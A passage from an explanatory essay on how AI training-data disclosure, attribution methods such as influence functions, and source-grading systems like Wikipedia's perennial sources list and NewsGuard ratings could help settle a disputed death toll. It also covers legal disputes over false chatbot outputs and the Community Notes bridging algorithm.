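|---|---|---|
| Agency passages that pass the filter | 60% | 20% |
| Times each agency passage is used | 1 | 1 |
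| Archive passages that pass the filter | 10% | 80% |
| Times each archive passage is used | 1 | 3 |
| Training exposures to 12 | 600 | 200 |
| Training exposures to 74 | 40 | 960 |

The number 12 appears in 94 percent of these exposures for developer A's model, while 74 appears in 83 percent for developer B's. Both developers could file the same summary, since they crawled the same sites and might well fall in the same range for total text. An additional column listing the number of tokens each domain contributed over the whole training run would reveal the difference, but the Commission doesn't ask for one.

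Orr makes a different objection, that lists of contents tell readers what developers included but not why. Developers make many decisions about data as they go along and later describe them as a tidy sequence of steps. If developer A published its numbers, the archive would learn that the filter had rejected 90 percent of its passages, but not whether the cause was the format, the language or a decision about the subject.

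### Tracing an answer by its wording

Data attribution starts from an answer and looks for the training documents behind it. The simplest method is to search for shared wording. The Allen Institute for AI offers this for its Olmo models through OLMoTrace, which Liu, Blanton and colleagues describe in *OLMoTrace* (2025). It works in four steps:

1. It finds the longest stretches of the answer that appear word for word in the training data.
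2. It keeps the long and unusual stretches and drops common phrases.
3. It retrieves training documents that contain them.
4. It ranks those documents by how closely they match the whole exchange.

The search takes a few seconds, even though the training data contains several trillion tokens. It is fast because an index lists every position in the data, sorted alphabetically by the text that follows it. The program can look up a phrase by repeatedly halving the range, much as a person looks up a word in a dictionary. With 4 trillion positions, this takes about 42 steps.

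If an Olmo model answered that "12 people died when police broke up the demonstration", OLMoTrace might retrieve the agency's story and its reprints. An outsider could then read them and see that they all come from one source.

But matching might find nothing relevant if the model wrote "a dozen deaths" instead. A page that quotes the official figure to dispute it would match as well as one that endorses it. Liu, Blanton and colleagues warn that a match doesn't show that a document caused the answer or supports it.

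The method also needs the training data, so outsiders can't use it on GPT or Claude. For those models they have to rely on indirect evidence, such as whether a model can complete phrases from official Chinese articles.

### Estimating a document's influence

Influence estimation asks how the answer would change if a document had not been in the training data. The direct way to find out is to remove the document and train the model again, which is far too expensive to do for each of billions of documents. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted a shortcut from statistics. For a model trained on n documents, it estimates the effect of removing one of them as

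change in answer ≈ (1/n) × g(answer) · H⁻¹ g(document)

Here g(answer) is the direction in which the model's parameters would move to make the answer more probable, and g(document) is the direction that would make the model worse at predicting the document. H measures how strongly the training data as a whole constrains the parameters in each direction, and dividing by it gives more weight to the less constrained directions. The result is negative if making the model worse at predicting the document would also make the answer less probable.

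The example where 80 passages give 12 and 20 give 74 is small enough to check. The formula predicts that removing one of the 80 passages would lower the model's 80 percent probability for 12 by 0.20 percentage points, and that removing one of the 20 would raise it by 0.80. Recounting the remaining 99 passages gives true changes of 0.20 and 0.81.

Each passage that gives 74 therefore has four times as much influence on the answer 12 as each passage that gives 12. An auditor who ranked documents by the size of their influence would put the dissenting ones first, even though the answer came from the majority.

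The estimates for single documents also can't be added up to find the effect of removing a large group. Removing 40 of the 80 passages would lower the probability of the answer "12" to 66.7 percent, but adding up 40 single estimates gives 72 percent. Removing all 80 would lower it to zero, but the sum of the estimates gives 64 percent. Several hundred reprints can therefore determine an answer together even though each has a negligible influence, and an audit that checks documents one at a time could miss this.

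Real models need further approximations. For a model with 8 billion parameters, H would have 64 billion billion entries, and g(document) would take up 16 gigabytes per document at two bytes per number. Researchers therefore simplify H and compress g(document).

Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, applied such methods to Anthropic models with up to 52 billion parameters. A document's influence fell almost to zero when its key phrases appeared in the reverse order of the question and answer. So if a question names the demonstration and the answer gives the death toll, a report that mentions them in that order might affect the answer, while one that gives the toll first might hardly affect it.

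### Do the influential documents state the fact?

*Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) found that the training passages that most influence a model's factual answer often don't state the fact. It is probably the largest test of this question that a reader will meet.

The researchers traced facts in a model with 8 billion parameters through a pretraining corpus of more than 160 billion tokens. To check whether a document mattered, they trained the model on it for one more step and measured how much more probable the correct answer became.

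Their method was the best at finding documents that changed the answer. But BM25, a decades-old search formula that compares words without using the model, was better at finding documents that stated the fact. Many influential documents stated it, while others only made the answer more likely in general, for instance by repeating a common name or showing what kind of answer such questions have. By the same logic, reports of 12 deaths at other demonstrations could raise the probability of 12 at this one. The documents that influenced an answer and those that stated the fact overlapped more in larger models with more training, so the gap may be smaller in commercial models.

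Other tests give reasons for caution about attribution methods, which trace a model's answers to its training data. *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) found that influence functions, one such method, performed poorly in most of its experiments, partly because a change in a model's parameters doesn't reliably correspond to a change in its behaviour. *DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for attribution methods, found that no method was best at every task and that simpler methods could sometimes compete with more complex ones.

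Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) report much more accurate influence estimates in *MAGIC*, which calculates how each training example affects the result through the entire training run. The calculation has to start again for each new answer, so it would take an enormous amount of computation for a commercial model. For now, an auditor could use text search to find the documents that state a death toll, and use influence estimates only for a few important answers.

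### The developers' case for secrecy

Developers argue that their data choices are trade secrets. The European Commission partly accepts this and designed its disclosure form to protect information about how companies curate data and train models. The argument is stronger for mixture weights, which can take many experiments to find, than for a list of domains that any competitor's crawler can visit. The Allen Institute for AI publishes its data and its recipe, but as a nonprofit it has less to lose than a company that sells access to its models.

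Orr writes that copyright lawsuits have also encouraged developers to be secretive about their datasets. Reddit, for example, sued Anthropic in 2025 for allegedly scraping its users' comments, and the AI Accountability Lab found no information about scraped domains in Anthropic's summary. Avoiding lawsuits is a weak public justification for secrecy, since one purpose of the EU's rule is to help rightsholders enforce their rights.

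The risk of manipulation is a better reason for withholding some details. If a developer published its quality classifier, the people behind a network like Pravda could rewrite their pages until they scored well. Publishing how much text each domain contributed to a finished model would help them less, because they could no longer change that model, although they might learn which sites to target next. Disclosing how search results are ranked is riskier, since a publisher can change a page today and see the effect in tomorrow's answers.

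### Checking without publishing

Developers could let auditors see what they keep from the public. The AI Office can already demand documents, and Martino Lena mentions a Hungarian proposal to put EU safety teams inside the leading companies. The Transparency Index credits IBM with giving outside bodies such as auditors access to its training data. An auditor with such access could count the pages from state-controlled outlets that remain after filtering, including repeats, and publish only the total. This would give the public a figure that no current summary contains while keeping the data recipe secret, but the public would have to trust the auditor.

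The human-rights group might be satisfied with knowing whether a model was trained on its list. Shen and colleagues call this membership access, and point out that it is harder to provide when a text is short or appears in several places. The full list of names would be easy to recognise, but the figure 74 alone would match millions of pages. Developers could also report how many times they used the list in training, because a yes could mean once or a thousand times.

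Only insiders can expose some false statements. Shen and colleagues note that questioning a model cannot reveal whether a company got consent for its data or paid its data workers what it reported. The AI Office has opened a complaint tool and a whistleblower tool, which could help in such cases.

Martino Lena proposes that companies disclose the judgements behind their safety claims in a common public format, while remaining free to decide how they make them. Developers could disclose their choices of sources in the same way, stating whether they exclude any outlets, whose list they use, how often they repeat the sites they favour most, and why. The group would then know which rule might have kept its list out of the data, though still not whether the list was in it.

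## Records of disputes: how a source's standing can be challenged

Even if the human-rights group found out which rule had excluded its list, it would need someone to hear its objection and change the rule. AI companies have few procedures for this. But Wikipedia's volunteers and the ratings company NewsGuard have graded sources for years, and there are records of what happened when publishers objected.

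### How Wikipedia grades sources

Editors of the English Wikipedia discuss sources on a public page called the reliable sources noticeboard. An editor who wants a lasting decision opens a request for comment, in which other editors present evidence and arguments. Someone then reads the discussion and writes a summary of the consensus. If a source comes up repeatedly, editors add it to a list of "perennial sources", which they began in 2018. The list has five grades:

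| Grade | What it means for editors | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Generally reliable | They can normally cite it | New York Times, Al Jazeera, Amnesty International |
| Marginally reliable | It depends on the case | China Daily, National Review |
| Generally unreliable | They should normally avoid it | Daily Kos, The Federalist |
| Deprecated | They may cite it only in exceptional cases | RT, Occupy Democrats, Newsmax |
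| Blacklisted | The software rejects links to it | Natural News, ZoomInfo |

Wikipedia uses blacklisting mostly for spam. According to its page on deprecated sources, editors can still technically link to a deprecated source. Wikipedia's *Reliable sources/Perennial sources* list covers only sources that editors have discussed repeatedly, so a small human-rights group would probably have no grade.

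Some grades depend on the subject or the date. Editors consider the New York Post marginal on entertainment and generally unreliable on everything else. They could likewise accept a state news agency's football scores but reject its death tolls. They rate the technology site CNET generally reliable up to October 2020, disputed for the next two years, and generally unreliable from November 2022, when it began publishing error-filled articles written by AI.

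### The Daily Mail

Wikipedia editors had argued about the Daily Mail, a British tabloid, since at least early 2015, according to a Wikimedia Foundation statement in Press Gazette. They opened a request for comment in January 2017. On February 8, they concluded that the paper was "generally unreliable", citing its reputation for poor fact-checking, sensationalism and "flat-out fabrication", according to CNN (2017).

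One editor argued that Wikipedia would lose nothing, because other papers would also report any event that really happened, so an event reported only by the Mail probably hadn't happened. *What's the Truth, What's the Use?*, The Wikipedian's blog post about the decision, also gives a counterexample. The National Enquirer, another tabloid, was once alone in reporting that the presidential candidate John Edwards had had an affair and a child, and the story was true. The human-rights group is also the only source for its figure of 74, so an editor who applied the argument to every source would reject its list.

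TeeVeeed, Milowent and Forsyth (2017) wrote in Wikipedia's own newspaper that the press called the decision a ban and that some editors objected to the word. The decision took effect slowly. Nieman Lab quoted an estimate that it would affect 12,000 links, and The Outline found that the filter meant to warn editors about the Mail wasn't yet active. But in 2023, Aitolkyn Baigutanova and colleagues found that the median lifespan of a citation fell by more than two-thirds after editors deprecated or blacklisted its source.

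The Mail contested the decision, and The Times accused the editors of disliking the Mail's opinions. Some editors had argued that the Mail was reliable on certain subjects, or had been in earlier decades. Editors reconsidered the decision in 2018 and upheld it.

### Is the list politically biased?

Larry Sanger, a co-founder of Wikipedia, thinks partisan bias explains why editors accept CNN and the Washington Post but avoid The Federalist and The Epoch Times. According to DiResta's *Source Wars and Bespoke Realities*, he wants to abolish what he calls "source blacklists". Editors reply that bias is different from unreliability, and that they have also deprecated left-wing outlets such as Occupy Democrats and MintPress News. They rated Fox News generally reliable in 2010 despite its politics, and years later downgraded its coverage of science and politics over specific failings, such as playing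 down Covid-19.

A few left-wing names on the list don't prove that editors apply the same standard to both sides. Puyu Yang and Giovanni Colavizza studied the news sources that Wikipedia articles cite and found a moderate but systematic liberal lean, even after controlling for the outlets' factual reliability. This supports the critics, but the reliability scores came from another ratings site, and errors in them could account for some of the lean.

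The political scientist Sverrir Steinsson argues that decisions about sources also changed who edits Wikipedia. Editors who favoured conspiracy theories, pseudoscience or conservative positions lost disputes, and some left, which made it easier for the rest to agree on stricter rules. Steinsson thinks this made Wikipedia more resistant to pseudoscience. A conservative critic could describe the same history as one side taking over the process.

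### How NewsGuard scores a site

NewsGuard's *Website Rating Process and Criteria* sets out the nine pass-or-fail criteria its staff use to score news sites. The table applies them to the demonstration. Suppose the human-rights group does not name its donors, director or authors, for their safety, and published no corrections in the past year because it found no mistakes. Suppose also that the state news agency repeats the ministry's false death toll without question but otherwise meets every criterion.

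| Criterion | Maximum | Human-rights group | State news agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't publish significant falsehoods | 22 | 22 | 0 |
| Gathers and presents information responsibly | 18 | 18 | 0 |
| Corrects errors | 12.5 | 0 | 12.5 |
| Separates news from opinion | 12.5 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| Avoids deceptive headlines | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Discloses ownership and financing | 7.5 | 0 | 7.5 |
| Labels advertising | 7.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
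| Says who is in charge | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Names its authors | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Total | 100 | 70 | 60 |

Both sites would be "Credible with Exceptions", the label for scores from 60 to 74. A reader could not tell from the label alone which death toll to believe. NewsGuard acknowledges that the rule on naming authors is a weakness where journalists are in danger.

NewsGuard gives publishers a more direct say than Wikipedia does. It asks for comment before publishing a failing mark, includes the reply with its explanation of the score, and publishes complaints on its website, but it decides those complaints itself. NewsGuard's *Updates to Ratings* reports that nearly a quarter of rated sites have changed something to get a higher score. That shows publishers can improve their ratings, though a site can gain up to 25 points through better disclosure and labelling without becoming more accurate.

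NewsGuard initially gave the Daily Mail's website a failing grade, but in January 2019, after discussions with the Mail, it admitted a mistake and changed the rating, Nieman Lab reported. Only months earlier, Wikipedia's editors had confirmed their decision against the paper. The two systems use different criteria, so both outcomes could be right, but the weight a developer gives the Mail would depend heavily on which system they follow.

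### NewsGuard and the Federal Trade Commission

NewsGuard licenses its ratings to advertisers that want to avoid unreliable sites. In November 2024, Andrew Ferguson, a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US competition and consumer-protection agency, accused NewsGuard of leading "collusive ad-boycotts" against conservative and independent media. In May 2025, under Ferguson as chairman, the FTC demanded NewsGuard's records going back to 2018, including records on its methods and customers.

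NewsGuard called this retaliation for its journalism and asked the FTC to withdraw the demand. Ferguson replied in *Order Denying Petition to Quash Civil Investigative Demand* that the FTC was investigating whether advertisers and ad agencies had illegally agreed to withhold advertising by using shared lists. Sixteen other demands were outstanding, some to organisations that didn't rate news, and NewsGuard hadn't changed what it published. NewsGuard said its legal costs had exceeded 28 percent of its revenue from the advertising services under investigation.

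The FTC's stated reason isn't absurd, because competition law can apply to an agreement between rivals even if the ratings they use are fair. But few people would consider the appeal independent, because Ferguson was deciding whether his own statements showed a retaliatory motive.

NewsGuard (2026) took the dispute to a federal court in February. In April, the FTC dropped its demand because it had reached settlements with the advertising companies Dentsu, WPP and Publicis. The U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *FTC demands records from NewsGuard about its media ratings* reports that the settlements bar the companies from directing advertisers' money based on views about the truthfulness of news or adherence to journalistic standards, unless an advertiser explicitly asks. The FTC later announced a similar order against Havas, so all six of the largest agencies are now under such orders. NewsGuard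 told the court that the settlement with the first three had harmed it further, and accused the FTC of trying to stop it from selling its services to advertising agencies.

Judge Dabney Friedrich refused to block the FTC's actions while the case continues because NewsGuard hadn't shown irreparable harm. NewsGuard appealed, and an appeals court panel questioned its lawyer about the same issue, as Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders* reports. Friedrich's ruling doesn't settle whether the FTC retaliated. Media Matters, a progressive media watchdog, had won an injunction against a similar demand, which the FTC also dropped in April, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker.

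Techdirt's *Newsmax Didn’t Like Its NewsGuard Rating, So The FTC Attacked NewsGuard* (2026) traces the conflict to a conservative broadcaster's anger about its rating. If that is right, a regulator helped a publisher that was unhappy with its rating, without having to show that the rating was wrong. AI companies could face similar pressure. In July 2026, the FTC sought comments on a policy statement about the accuracy of AI. Masnick and Bode argue in *unfair and deceptive* that the statement would let the agency punish answers it considers "woke".

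### Challenging an AI company

People have fewer options when a false statement comes from an AI assistant. European data-protection law requires companies to keep personal data accurate and lets people ask them to correct or erase it. Defamation law covers false statements that damage a reputation. Three disputes from 2025 show that both kinds of law have little to do with sources.

Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian, asked ChatGPT about himself and read that he had murdered two of his sons. The answer mixed this invention with true details, including his home town. In March 2025, the privacy group noyb asked Norway's data-protection authority to make OpenAI delete the false output, adjust its model and pay a fine. By then, a general product update had let ChatGPT search the web for information about people. Its answer about Holmen now came from retrieved pages instead of the model's memory,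 and it no longer repeated the accusation. noyb objected that the false information might still be inside the model.

The American radio host Mark Walters sued OpenAI for damages after ChatGPT told a journalist that Walters had been accused of embezzlement. In May 2025, a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI. It found that the journalist hadn't believed the answer, that OpenAI had warned users about errors, and that Walters had shown neither negligence nor harm. The court did not order OpenAI to change anything. ChatGPT had made up the accusation, so there was no bad source to remove.

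Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, sued Meta in April 2025 for more than $5 million because its assistant had falsely linked him to the 2021 attack on the US Capitol. Meta settled in August, and Starbuck agreed to advise the company on political bias in its AI. Their joint statement described no change in sources. The private settlement still gave Starbuck a chance to influence the system from inside, which few publishers have, and people with other politics had no part in it.

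Companies can also suppress an answer without correcting it. In late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT broke off whenever it was about to write certain names, including that of Brian Hood, an Australian mayor it had falsely described as a criminal. Blocking a name prevents the false claim, but it also prevents any true answer that contains the name.

None of these routes would help the human-rights group much. A death toll isn't personal data about a living person, and an assistant that gives the toll as 12 hasn't defamed anyone. The group might have a case if the assistant said the group had invented the names. Otherwise, the group can use a feedback form, which gives it no right to a reply, or block crawlers, which would remove its own evidence.

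### Logs, appeals and chosen sources

A public change log would help outsiders find out why an AI system's answers changed. If OpenAI had published one in August 2026, Reddit could have checked whether a change in how the system searched came just before Reddit's citations fell. Wikipedia's software records every edit automatically, but a company that updates its log by hand can leave out the relevant change, as xAI did with one of Grok's instructions.

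An appeal body could hear complaints from publishers. Meta has an Oversight Board, an outside panel that can overrule its decisions to remove posts. Disputes over a source's weight are harder to decide than disputes over a removed post, because the panel would have to determine the right weight instead of just ordering the company to restore something. An appeal body could more easily review yes-or-no decisions, such as a site's exclusion from a search index, and require the company to give reasons.

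Users could also choose their own sources, as Google already lets them do for some news results. Sanger has similarly proposed parallel Wikipedia articles with openly declared viewpoints. One risk is that people choose only sources they agree with. DiResta tried the assistant on Truth Social, Donald Trump's social network, and found that it cited almost only conservative outlets. Yet it answered that the 2020 election wasn't stolen, because the Fox News stories it cited had acknowledged this. A narrow list of sources doesn't always produce a partisan answer, but its users depend on those outlets to correct themselves.

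### Agreement across opposed groups

Bridging methods give more weight to judgements shared by people who usually disagree. The best-known example is Community Notes on X, where volunteers write notes on misleading posts and others rate whether the notes are helpful. A helpful rating counts as 1 and an unhelpful one as 0. A simplified version of the model predicts each rating as

rating ≈ μ + u + n + f × g

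Here μ is the average level of all ratings, and u measures how generous the rater is. The term f × g measures the match between the rater's viewpoint, f, and the note's, g. The algorithm infers viewpoints from rating patterns, so raters don't have to declare a party. The remaining term, n, is the note's appeal regardless of viewpoint. X generally shows a note as helpful if n reaches about 0.4.

Suppose there are two camps, with f = 1 and f = −1, all raters are equally generous (u = 0), and μ is 0.3. The first camp rates a note 1 and the second rates it 0. The model fits this with g = 0.5 and n = 0.2, so the note doesn't appear. If the first camp sends 90 raters and the second sends 10, the note's average rating is 0.9, but n is still 0.2. A second note that both camps rate 0.8 has a lower average, but its n is 0.5, and X shows it. (The real algorithm also penalises large values, which changes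 the numbers somewhat.)

The notes that appear are often accurate. Researchers at the University of California San Diego checked a sample of 205 notes about Covid-19 vaccines and judged about 97 percent accurate. Isaac Slaughter and colleagues estimated in 2025 that attaching a note cut a post's later reposts by 46 percent. But notes often arrive late, and the reduction over the post's whole life was only about 12 percent. Many accurate notes never appear. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, found that 74 percent of 283 misleading posts about the 2024 US election had accurate notes that X didn't show to all users.

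Ratings of whole news sites give more direct evidence about sources. In 2019, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked nearly 2,000 Americans how much they trusted 60 sites, then gave Democrats' and Republicans' ratings equal weight. The results correlated at 0.90 with the ratings of professional fact-checkers. However, people tended to distrust sites they didn't know, which would count against a small human-rights group even if it was careful.

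Bridging rewards agreement between opposed groups, which is only indirect evidence of truth. Such groups are less likely to share the same mistakes, so their agreement is stronger evidence than agreement within one group. But the ministry's supporters can keep the group's list from ever passing by rejecting every report of a massacre. Bridging also easily lets through falsehoods that both sides believe.

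### When organised groups take over an appeal

Any process open to the human-rights group is also open to the ministry, which can pay people to take part every day. Wikipedia's smaller editions show the risk. A 2021 review published by the Wikimedia Foundation concluded that a group of administrators had controlled the Croatian edition for about a decade and used it to promote nationalist versions of history. The Persian edition relies heavily on Iranian state media, which the English edition deprecates. An open process needs enough independent participants to resist an organised group, and languages with little independent news may also have few independent editors.

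Outside pressure is harder to judge, because people affected by a decision have a right to object. In 2024, about 120 Wikipedia editors spent two months discussing the Anti-Defamation League, an American group that fights antisemitism, and rated it generally unreliable on the Israeli–Palestinian conflict but reliable on hate groups and extremism elsewhere. More than 40 Jewish organisations criticised the decision. The Wikimedia Foundation replied that it doesn't intervene in the community's decisions about sources. That policy protects editors from people with influence at the foundation, but it also means a publisher can appeal only to the community that ruled against it.

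A bridging algorithm can limit the advantage of having more raters, as the example with 90 raters shows, but only while it can tell the camps apart. The ministry could have its staff spend several months rating ordinary notes the way the opposition does, so that they look like opponents when they later support the figure of 12. An appeal body could instead draw its panels at random from a large pool of verified participants, so that sending more people to one case wouldn't help.

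Verification can also put people at risk. Republican members of Congress have demanded the names of Wikipedia's volunteer arbitrators, and Sanger also wants people with power over the site to be named. Names would help outsiders find conflicts of interest, but in the country where the demonstration took place, the police could also use them to identify who had argued for the figure of 74.
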